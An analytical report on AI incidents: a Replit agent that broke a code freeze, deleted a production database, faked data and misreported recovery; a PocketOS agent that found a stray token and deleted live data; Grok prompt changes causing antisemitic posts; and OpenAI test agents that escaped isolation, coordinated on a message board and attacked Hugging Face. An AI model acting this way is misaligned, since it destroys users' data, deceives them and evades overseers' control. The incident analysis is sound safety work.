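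In August 2026, under its new process, OpenAI again launched a model when one kind of test indicated a problem and another did not, somewhat as it had in April 2025. It was replacing ChatGPT's default model with versions of GPT-5.6. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable answers fell from 96.7% for the previous default to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that tests with real users showed no increase in undesirable answers and that the company launched the model. This decision had better support than the one in April 2025 because the online test looked for bad answers instead of relying on approval, and the simulations were deliberately difficult. OpenAI also published the disagreement between the tests and said it would investigate.

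Neither that document nor OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers the default model released in May, gives a sycophancy score among its safety results. Both report tests that use simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI had expanded its work on these subjects in October 2025, when it reported consulting more than 170 mental health experts. Such tests cover some of the most dangerous situations, but a model could pass them and still praise a hopeless business plan. OpenAI may be testing for that without publishing the results. When the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, Silberling wrote in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026) that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

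The pressure to please users also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Turley told staff that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a test that any developer can now use and that does not depend on users' approval. It contains 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing, each with a note on whether the user's claim holds up. A grading model sorts the answers into seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags agreement only where the claim called for correction. The grading model matched people's judgments about 92% of the time. Each test uses a single new message, so SycoDrift would not show how a model's flattery develops during a conversation. A developer that used SycoDrift's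 scores as a training reward would need a different test before launch.

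## Grok's 2025 outputs, from company statements and published prompts

xAI, an AI company led by Elon Musk, develops the chatbot Grok. On the social network X, which xAI also owns, anyone can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. Three times in 2025, a change to the instructions behind Grok led to answers that xAI disowned. OpenAI's flattery problem began with a newly trained model, whereas xAI's explanations all concern the text that Grok received.

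Those explanations are short. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI's account of the February change. VentureBeat reprints the company's statement about May, and a Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, reprints the one about July. Other evidence comes from journalists and from the system prompts that xAI has published since May 2025 on GitHub, a website where programmers share files and their edit histories. The analysis below is a reconstruction from these records, not a published CAST analysis.

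### Three changes

| | February 2025 | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Someone told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation | Someone told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic | A code update added a set of old instructions |
| Who changed it | An unnamed employee who used to work at OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated |
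| How long it lasted | Not stated | From about 3:15 AM on May 14; end not stated | About 16 hours, from 11 PM on July 7 |
| How people noticed | Users read the instruction in Grok's prompt | Users saw the replies | Staff saw the replies, according to xAI |
| What xAI did or promised | Removed the instruction | Promised to publish its prompts, tighten review and monitor answers around the clock | Deleted the instructions, repeated its tests, and added monitoring and pre-release checks |

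The May replies were conspicuous because they had nothing to do with the questions. People who asked about a baseball player or a photo of a dog got paragraphs about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. New York Times reporter Aric Toler first documented the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. Deleting them limits the harm but also removes evidence unless xAI kept copies.

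In July, Grok praised Hitler and endorsed violence against Jews. It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to a July 21 letter to Musk from 16 members of Congress (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

The loss is the harm to people whom such posts vilify or mislead. The hazard is that Grok answers the public under instructions whose effects nobody has checked. One safety constraint is that no instruction may reach the public bot before someone has tested what it does. A second is that if an untested instruction does reach the bot, xAI must detect and remove it before many people have seen the results. Both constraints apply whether or not the instruction was approved, because an approved instruction can do as much harm as an unapproved one.

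### Management of change

Leveson observes that accidents usually follow a change in the system or its surroundings. Management of change requires someone to review what a planned change will do to safety before it takes effect. Leveson writes that companies too often skip this review or do it carelessly.

Nobody submits an unplanned change for review, so the company has to watch for it. Leveson argues that counting leaks, a common way for chemical plants to spot trouble early, would not have revealed the growing risk before the major accidents of recent decades. She recommends writing down the assumptions a design's safety depends on and checking whether each still holds. At Moerdijk, the assumption that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene had stopped being true years before the explosion.

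Even a small edit to a system prompt is in effect a new release of the product, because it applies to every later reply. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI says in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) that such a change can alter a chatbot's behavior quickly without a full update. By contrast, xAI tests a new model twice, according to its July statement, first alone and then connected to @grok, including its system prompt.

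Reading a prompt edit is a poor way to predict its effects. In early July 2025, xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The Decoder reports that the New York Times compared versions of Grok and found that, by July 11, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, a split that a reviewer could hardly have predicted from the edit's wording.

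The reviewer should therefore run the old and new prompts on the same few hundred posts and compare the replies. xAI could also use a new prompt for only 1% of replies at first. At July's peak, that would have meant about one post an hour with the neo-Nazi trope instead of 100. One post an hour is easy to miss, so a small release helps only if someone checks the replies.

The assumptions behind Grok's safety could be monitored in the way Leveson suggests. These four are inferred from the incidents, not taken from an xAI document:

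| Assumption | How xAI could check it | When it was false |
|---|---|---|
| A second person has approved every instruction in use | Software compares the prompt in use with the approved version and raises an alarm if they differ | February and May |
| The model receives no instructions besides the approved prompt | Software records the full text sent to the model and flags unapproved lines | July |
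| The public can read the instructions in use | Software publishes each prompt when it takes effect | July |
| Grok's replies are about the post they answer | Staff sample replies every hour and count those that change the subject | May |

### How one person could change the prompt

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said the employee who made the February change had thought it would help and had not asked anyone for confirmation. He added that this person had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". A CAST analysis would start from this account and ask why the software accepted the edit. His remark about culture does not explain that, because a long-serving employee with the same access could have made the same edit.

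The circumstances may explain why the edit seemed reasonable. xAI had released Grok 3 only the week before, and Babuschkin had already dealt with screenshots in which Grok named Musk and Trump as deserving the death penalty, a problem the company patched quickly. An employee who had just seen this might well have thought that quickly fixing another embarrassing answer was part of the job. An investigator would ask how staff made the earlier patch and whether anyone reviewed it.

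Babuschkin also said that xAI had reverted the instruction as soon as users pointed it out, and that "the system is working as it should". Publishing the prompt did help users find the problem, but this control works only after the public has received the answers, and it depends on people outside xAI reading the prompt. The February incident had shown that one person could change what Grok told everyone, but if xAI's managers shared Babuschkin's view, they had little reason to treat it as a warning.

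Three months later, xAI said that someone had "circumvented" its review process for prompt changes. It did not say how, or whether the process had existed in February. The possible explanations call for different remedies:

- If employees could edit the prompt in use directly, the review was only a rule, and xAI needed software that rejects unapproved text.
- If an emergency route allowed edits without approval, xAI needed to limit who could use it and test those edits immediately afterwards.
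- If a colleague approved the edit without reading it, another mandatory approval might fail in the same way.
- If a senior person insisted on the edit, the reviewer needed the authority to refuse.

An emergency route would be reasonable, because a company is not safer if it needs two days of meetings to remove a harmful instruction. OpenAI's first repair for its flattering model was also a prompt edit.

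The record does not identify who made the May change. Newsday (2025) reports that it was an employee, but the company's statement mentions only an "unauthorized modification". Its promise to stop employees from editing the prompt without review suggests that an employee was responsible, but does not indicate how senior that person was.

Grok's own account adds no reliable evidence. It posted that "some rogue employee" had tweaked its prompts, but it may have been repeating the news. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* quotes the instruction but acknowledges that its exact wording is known only from Grok. A model can sometimes reproduce its prompt accurately, but it can also invent one. Such a quotation is more reliable if several people obtained the same text in separate conversations while the instruction was still in place.

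### The old instructions that returned in July

xAI attributed the July posts to software that runs before the language model and prepares the text it receives. An update to this software added instructions that xAI had retired but not deleted. To find out which mattered, staff experimented with the instructions, including by removing some of them. Willison (2025) quotes the three lines they held responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce hateful views that users had already expressed in the thread.

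Such experiments are better evidence than a guess from the wording, and OpenAI published nothing comparable about its April update. But xAI gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often the hateful replies appeared with or without each line.

The company also said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. This may be true of the trigger, since the model had not changed that night, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the posts. By xAI's account, a few lines about tone and engagement were enough to make Grok "ignore its core values", and how easily that happens depends on training. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, likewise concludes that training probably played a part. Running the same instructions and posts through other models would show how large that part was.

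A second change, which xAI's July statement does not mention, complicates the explanation. Just before the failure, xAI added the "politically incorrect" line to its published prompt. Czopek dates this edit to the July 4 weekend, and Hansen dates it to Monday, July 7. The Decoder reports that xAI removed the line from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts, which suggests that staff at least suspected it had contributed.

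The time of the first antisemitic post would help separate the effects of the two changes, because the code update cannot have caused any post made before 11 PM on July 7. xAI could also replay the posts that provoked the worst replies with the old instructions alone, the weekend's edit alone, both, and neither. If the replies turned hateful only with both, testing each change separately would not have revealed the danger.

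### Whether May's promises covered July

Two of xAI's three promises in May were to publish the prompt that employees edit and to prevent anyone from changing it without review. July's instructions came instead from code that added text automatically. xAI does not describe the July update as unauthorized, so engineers may have reviewed it properly as software without realizing that it would change Grok's instructions. The promised checks would have caught this only if they covered the complete text sent to the model.

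Publishing the prompts did not help either. Willison searched the history of the published prompts and did not find the line about offending people. He notes that xAI updated the collection by hand, and recommends that the company automatically publish each new prompt when it takes effect. Automatic publishing would still miss July's instructions if it covered only the main prompt file.

The third promise, a team monitoring Grok's answers day and night, did cover July, because such a team should catch bad answers whatever their cause. The update took effect at 11 PM. xAI says it observed the replies "on the morning of July 8" and began investigating immediately, but it did not switch off @grok until 3:13 PM, more than three hours after staff knew of the problem.

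It is not known whether the team existed by then, or whether anyone on it was allowed to switch off the bot. Staff may have hoped to find the faulty line first and avoid a shutdown. The company attributes the shutdown to "increased abusive usage", so staff may also have seen the problem as users provoking Grok. A rule set in advance could, for example, have required the person on duty to turn off public replies after a few confirmed cases of praise for Hitler and look for the cause afterwards.

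The members of Congress asked xAI which of the checks from May it had put in place, and whether tests before the July update had shown any sign of antisemitism. They requested answers by August 11, 2025. No reply appears to be public.

### What published prompts can and cannot show

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compares eight companies and finds that only xAI and Anthropic disclose the system prompts of their leading models. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps but leaves out the descriptions of the model's tools. By November 2025, xAI had published prompts for several Grok products, including the bot on X, along with some of the text it inserts ahead of other companies' prompts.

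Published prompts are useful evidence because they give investigators the exact wording and date of an instruction, so they don't have to rely on the company's memory or on the chatbot. In July, Hansen could link a shift in Grok's answers to a particular edit within about a day. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers should also include the system prompt in their model reports, but an occasional report could easily miss instructions that were in use for only 16 hours.

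A published prompt does not show who wrote a line, who approved it, what tests they ran or how the model was trained. It also does not prove that the model received only that text, as the July incident showed. After xAI removed the February instruction, The Decoder found that Grok still avoided repeating its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump. Tests in April gave the same result, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI was using other controls, such as further training, but different search results or ordinary variation between answers could also explain the results. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about these other controls.

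### Since July 2025

xAI released Grok 4 within days of the July failure, without the safety report that leading developers usually publish, according to Fortune (2025). The permission to be politically incorrect, which xAI had removed from Grok 3's prompt, was in Grok 4's. By July 15, the company was repairing the new model with another prompt edit. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme about the previous week's posts, in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". It also looked up Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. xAI published the edit, as Willison notes, which was an improvement on the previous week. It did not say how it had tested the new wording.

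xAI's later safety policies say little about such edits. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August 20, describes Grok's presence on X as a way to observe risks and respond to them rapidly. This is close to Babuschkin's view in February, and it again relies on the public to receive the bad answers first. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, adds periodic audits and automatic alerts. Both documents say xAI "may" carry out a postmortem that looks at systemic factors such as safety culture, much as CAST would, but neither requires one.

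The version of xAI's policy that took effect in June 2026 (xAI, 2026) lists system prompts among the safeguards. It also lists events that may lead to a new evaluation, such as an updated model or a serious incident, but prompt edits are not on that list. A more general clause would cover an edit that materially changed the risk, but staff would have to test the edit to know whether it did. These policies mainly concern catastrophic risks, so xAI may have a stricter internal rule for everyday prompt changes.

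Around the end of 2025, Grok produced sexualized images of real people, including children, without their consent, as Masnick and Bode recount on Techdirt. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that two state attorneys general have since sued several of Musk's companies, alleging that the feature was deliberate. If it was, a check for unauthorized edits would have allowed it, and only a review of its effect on safety could have stopped it. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) reports that in August 2026 users made Grok post offensive messages, apparently through text in their own profiles, and that text is also outside the published prompt.

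The same month, some people using Grok's website received paragraphs of gibberish. Syzov's *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (2026) reports that they noticed it on a Wednesday morning. A day later, Grok's account on X was still directing them to a status page that listed no incidents. The fault seems to have affected only a small group, and its cause is unknown, so it may not have involved a prompt. But the episode raises doubts about whether complaints reach the people who monitor Grok's answers. Syzov adds that xAI had lost most of its founding team and at least 50 researchers and engineers. After July's failure, an investigator would want to know which remaining staff remember what retired instructions are still in the code.

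## Deleted production databases, from users' accounts

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted the live contact database of SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. The agent came from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want, a practice called vibe coding. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was posting about the project on X every day, and his posts are the main record. Many of them are screenshots of the agent's messages, so much of the evidence of what the agent did comes from the agent itself. In April 2026, another agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a software company. Its founder also published a long account, and this time the hosting company published its own version. In both analyses below, the events are again reconstructed from such records.

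### Nine days on Replit

Lemkin was building a web app around a database of business contacts. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* reports that the agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so Anthropic was the developer, Replit the operator and Lemkin the user. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent deleted a production database, which holds a product's live data, as opposed to a development database, which is a separate one for trying things out.

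The sequence below comes mainly from posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), and from a reply by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad.

| July 2025 | Event | Whose word it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | The agent covers up bugs with fake data and fake reports | Lemkin |
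| 17 or 18 | The agent deletes data from the production database | Lemkin and Masad |
| 17 or 18 | It does so with the command "npm run db:push", removing records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies | The agent, in Lemkin's screenshots |
| 18 | The agent tells Lemkin that he cannot get the data back, but a rollback works | Lemkin; Masad confirms that backups existed |
| 20 | Masad announces fixes | Masad |
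| 20 | The agent breaks another freeze | Lemkin |

Masad's confirmation is the strongest evidence here, because he had good reason to play the deletion down. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* lists five press reports, but they rely mainly on Lemkin's posts and should not be counted as five independent sources. The Stack notes that Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

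Some details changed in the retelling. An AI-generated entry in a monitor run by the OECD, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, calls the loss permanent and says the agent invented data to hide it. But Lemkin got the data back, and TechTarget dates his complaint about fake data to July 17, before he reported the deletion. Lemkin also said, without giving a clear date, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. He had told it "eleven times in ALL CAPS" not to do something, which seems to mean creating the fictional people in The Register's account but means making changes during the freeze in SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. The chat log would settle when the agent created the fictional people and what he had told it not to do.

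### A freeze made of text

The loss is business data, along with the work of rebuilding it. The hazard is that work on unfinished software can change live data. Two safety constraints follow: development work must not alter live data without the owner's approval, and if data does disappear, the owner must be able to find out quickly what is recoverable and restore it. Four controllers could have helped to enforce them:

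| Controller | Responsibility | Role in the loss | Belief | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemkin | Decide what the agent may change | Relied on written orders; asked the agent what was recoverable | The preview and production databases were separate | No developer on the project; more than 100 hours of work in nine days |
| Replit | Give users safe defaults and a way to stop the agent | Let the agent write to live data; offered no enforceable freeze | Unknown | One shared database made changes simpler |
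| Agent | Change only what the user allows; report accurately | Ran the command; gave wrong advice on recovery | Unknown, apart from what it wrote afterwards | No access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks |
| Anthropic | Train models to follow such orders | Supplied models that did not follow this one reliably | Unknown | Unknown |

In a team of programmers, whoever declares a freeze can usually enforce it by revoking people's rights to publish changes. Lemkin could only give the agent written instructions. His order was in the conversation and in a file of directives, which told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission, but no software checked the agent's commands against either. SaaStr describes enforcing a true freeze as "simply impossible" on Replit at the time. Repeating the order in capitals may have made compliance more likely, but it could not stop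 a command. Replit also had no planning-only mode, so even Lemkin's questions during the freeze went to an agent that could still run commands.

Lemkin knew that the agent ignored freezes, because he complained about it in the same thread. His decision to carry on makes more sense given that, as SaaStr writes, "we never thought" the preview and live versions would share a database. If the databases had been separate, he would have lost only some code when the agent broke a freeze. More training in the rule never to touch the production database would not have helped, because he already knew it and quoted it as something his chief technology officer had taught him.

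*Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, by an employee named Thom, explains that Replit's default of sharing one database had made changes simpler. A new column for phone numbers, for example, didn't have to be added twice. A spokesperson told The Cyber Express, for *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025), that users had always been able to separate the databases but had to configure this manually. Replit was courting the people least likely to know they needed to do this, and its marketing featured an operations manager "with 0 coding skills". An investigator would ask Replit how many customers had ever changed the default, and whether anyone had looked at that figure.

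### Asking the agent about the damage

After the deletion, Lemkin asked the agent whether the data still existed. The agent answered that rollbacks did not cover databases and that it had destroyed all versions. But according to Replit's quick-start guide, as quoted in The Stack, a rollback also reverts database changes.

The Stack suggests Lemkin should have read the manual. He could have, but Replit had given him an assistant that answered questions about the platform fluently, and nothing in the answer indicated that it had no source. Masad said the agent lacked access to the proper internal documents. A wrong guess is therefore at least as plausible as the lie Lemkin suspected, but determining which it was would require seeing the text the agent had received.

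In either case, the weakness in the control structure is that Lemkin's feedback about the damage came through the agent that had caused it. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, quotes him as saying that he would challenge such a claim next time. A better remedy would be a page that lists the available restore points straight from the database system, so the user doesn't have to decide whether to trust the agent.

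The guide describes rollback as affecting the development environment. Lemkin's live data was in that environment too, so the shared database that exposed his data may also have made it easy to recover.

### "Panicked instead of thinking"

When Lemkin asked the agent why it had acted, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025). Many headlines repeated the word "panicked". In a CAST, a language model's account of what it believed is much weaker evidence than a human operator's, which is normally among the best because the operator can remember what the panel showed.

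The model generates such an explanation the same way it generates any other text. Its context may include the earlier commands and results, but not a record of the computation that led from one to the other. People explaining a disaster at work often say they panicked, so the model is likely to use that word in an apology regardless of what happened inside it.

The agent's answer also closely matched the wording of the question. Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze", and it answered that it had done so "without permission during an active code and action freeze". The answer shows only that those words were in the conversation by then. The freeze may not have affected the model's computation when it wrote the command. The order may not even have been in the text the model received, since software that manages very long conversations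 often shortens the earlier parts.

The explanation also leaves unclear how the records were lost. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company’s Entire Database and Lies About it* reports that the agent panicked on seeing an empty database and assumed the command would be safe. If the database was already empty, the command cannot have removed the records. Something else may have deleted them earlier, the agent's queries may have looked in the wrong place, or the agent may have got the order of events wrong. A reader who accepts "panicked" as the cause will miss these possibilities, which call for different fixes.

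Other records would be more informative. The full text that the model received just before the command would show whether it included the freeze and what the queries had returned. The log of commands would show their order. The database also keeps evidence, as Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* explains. PostgreSQL, the database software that Replit uses, counts the rows deleted from each table. A mass deletion leaves a large count, while removing and recreating a table resets the count to zero. Someone would have to copy these counts before a restore could overwrite them.

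The agent's account still gives investigators leads, such as the command it named, which they can look up in the log. NDTV reported that Masad promised a postmortem to find out exactly what had happened, but Replit does not appear to have published one.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened on April 24, 2026, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The agent searched for a token that would let it do this, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway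 a single command, which deleted the production database and its backups within nine seconds.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the data by April 27, according to a post by Crane quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The OECD's AI-generated entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, leaves out the recovery and reports a 30-hour outage, apparently because 30 hours had passed when Crane wrote his account.

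**The credential.** PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane did not know it could also delete storage. He writes that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious. The limits he lists for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, while Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. Limiting the token to the staging environment would have protected the production volume. But a token for managing the live site's addresses has to work in production, and Abdelwahab does not say that Railway could have stopped such a token from deleting things there.

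**The interface.** Someone who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through the API, the interface for programs, was immediate. Crane quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as responding that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had evaluations for it. But on April 13, a customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same API command and asked for help on Railway's forum (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee answered that the command bypassed the 48-hour safeguard and that the deletion was permanent. Railway's support staff knew of the hazard 11 days before PocketOS ran into it. They treated it as documented behavior, and the forum's software later marked the thread as solved. A CAST analyst would ask whether support staff had any way to report a dangerous design, and whether Cooper's evaluations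 covered only Railway's own agent.

Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, according to Crane, who quotes its documentation as saying that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab writes that the API command had made the backups "look unavailable" and that Railway also keeps disaster copies elsewhere. He does not specify which copy the recovered data came from. For more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Lemkin had also believed that recoverable data was lost, but he got the wrong information from an agent. At PocketOS, an ordinary dashboard and a slow answer from support gave a similar impression.

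Crane also asked his agent for an explanation, and he treats the reply as a confession "on the record, in writing". The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If true, this would be a valuable finding about the agent's process model, but anyone who knew the outcome could have written the same sentence. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* rightly advises caution about what a chatbot reports about itself.

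In its confession, the agent quoted a rule against destructive *git* commands (git tracks versions of code) and wrote that it had broken that rule. Deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a git command, so the rule as quoted did not cover what the agent did. Crane concludes that the agent violated every safety rule it had. An investigator who compared the rule with the command would also find a gap in the rules.

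### Which of Replit's fixes would have helped

Replit had announced its fixes nine months earlier. Applied at PocketOS, they would have had very different effects:

| Replit's fix | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases automatically | None by itself, because PocketOS already had a staging environment and the token worked outside it |
| Bar the agent from changing production data | Would have prevented the loss only if the bar had also covered tokens for outside services |
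| Make rollback easier | Would have allowed a quick recovery if Railway had offered it for deletions through the API |
| Add a planning-only mode | Probably none, because Cursor already had one and the agent's task involved making changes |
| Have the agent search the documentation | Perhaps, if the agent had looked up the command and stopped |

Replit told The Cyber Express that its agent could no longer modify production data "under any circumstance". But it also advised customers to control access to any outside systems themselves, and PocketOS's token was for an outside system.

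Of these measures, a delay during which deletions can be undone would have helped PocketOS most. Limiting how fast the agent could act would not have helped, because one command did all the damage, and no person could have intervened within nine seconds. A delay works even if the agent has the wrong token and is wrong about what it is deleting. Within days, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, and it now delays deleting backups as well.

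Railway's new delay protects only against deleted volumes. In a later forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database asked for the same rescue and was told that this was a very different scenario. Lemkin's agent had also used a database command, so the delay would not have helped him.

Railway was responsible for fixing the immediate deletion, the confusing tokens and the placement of the backups, and all three problems remained nine months after Replit's failure. Crane says that the day before the PocketOS deletion, Railway was promoting a service that connects AI agents to its platform. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but Crane does not say whether they were switched on for his project. He cites an earlier case in which Cursor staff acknowledged a critical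 bug in how its planning mode restricted the agent.

It is not known whether anyone at Railway or Cursor had studied the Replit case. If they had, they would have found Lemkin's posts and Masad's list of fixes, most prominently the separation of development from production. A hosting company that already offered separate environments could easily have concluded that it was safe. A postmortem would have been harder to dismiss if it had stated the constraint more generally: no credential within an agent's reach may irreversibly delete live data. Anthropic had trained the models in both cases, so an investigator would also want to know what it learned from the first.

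### The access-control objection

Many programmers would reply that we don't need a theory of AI accidents to understand these incidents. Lemkin's agent had write access to a live database, and PocketOS left a powerful token in a file. A faulty script or a new employee could have done the same damage. The remedies, such as narrow permissions and backups kept elsewhere, are decades old.

Good evidence supports this view. The customer who lost a volume on April 13 described it as their own mistake and did not mention an agent. Prisma, which makes database tools, admits in *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* that whenever a database got into a state that older versions of its software couldn't manage, the software suggested a command that wipes the database. People lost their data by following the suggestion, and agents later followed it too. The objection is also right that an investigator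 of either case should recommend better access control before better prompts.

But calling the loss "an access-control mistake" describes the conditions that produced it and doesn't explain why they persisted. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API deleted things immediately because it was built for scripts and automated pipelines. Somebody writes a script for one purpose and can test it beforehand. A token in a forgotten file is fairly safe as long as the only programs that read the file use the token as intended. PocketOS's agent went looking for a credential to do something nobody had asked for, which made an old weakness much more likely to cause a loss. Railway had designed its API around an assumption about who would call it, and that assumption was no longer true.

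The objection also holds only if the user knows what access control is. Replit and its competitors sell to people who don't, so the operator has to supply safe defaults.

Access control also would not have prevented every failure in Lemkin's case. An agent without permission to delete anything can still invent test results or tell its user that a backup does not exist.

Newer models have caused similar losses. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one, and that backups saved only some of the data. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) describes an agent in Anthropic's Claude Code that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Better models may make such errors less often per command, but people also let them run more commands and access more systems.

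Replit's current design largely answers the objection. According to its guide *Development and production*, the agent can only read a copy of the production data. It can still change the structure of the development database, and those changes reach the production database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy and waits for the user's approval. If the agent has renamed a column, the user must confirm that it is a rename, or Replit drops the data in it. The software enforces the wait for approval, but the protection then depends on whether someone who has never managed a database understands the question.

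## OpenAI's July 2026 agent incident, from an outside investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and data. OpenAI then let outsiders read the agents' records, which no company in the earlier cases had done. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, August 26. Neither report is a CAST analysis, so the control structure below is a reconstruction from both.

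### From May to July

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and return a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capability, so it ran the test without the filters its products use to block hacking. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to be isolated from the others.

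| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service that was meant only to supply software. Late in the month, an internal team sees some of this. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders find that agents in an ExploitGym run are using the service as a message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
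| July 4 to 6 | The agents' activity crashes the service. OpenAI finds that they have gained administrator rights, replaces the service and blocks the routes they used. |
| July 7 and 8 | Testing resumes, and agents set up a new message board. |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents attack Hugging Face, which shuts them out on July 13. |
| July 19 and 20 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |

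About 1,200 agents used the July board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR estimates that 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

The loss is Hugging Face's control over its systems and private data. The hazard is that agents under test can act on systems outside the test. One safety constraint is that the agents must reach only what the test provides. Another is that OpenAI must stop them before they do harm if they reach anything else. OpenAI detected the July activity six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, which was too late to enforce the second constraint.

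The attack slowed early on July 12 because a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but does not know what it was. A CAST analyst should find out, because whatever stopped the agents may have limited the damage more than any control OpenAI had designed for that purpose.

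### The structure around the test

| Controller | Responsibility | Role in the loss | What it believed or lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym's designers | Set tasks that measure hacking skill | Included tasks that no agent could solve as instructed | It is hard to tell whether a given vulnerability is usable |
| OpenAI's research staff | Run the test without affecting anything outside it | Launched agents that shared a service; resumed testing on July 7 | Presumably thought the repairs had restored isolation |
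| OpenAI's security responders | Notice and stop agents that get out | Let the June run continue; detected July's attack after it was over | Their leaders did not know how much the agents were communicating |
| Agents | Solve the task through the specified vulnerability only | Attacked Hugging Face | Believed a scorer would read their transcripts; had no obvious way to reach a person |
| Hugging Face | Protect its own systems | Let the agents in, then shut them out | Had no warning from OpenAI until July 20 |

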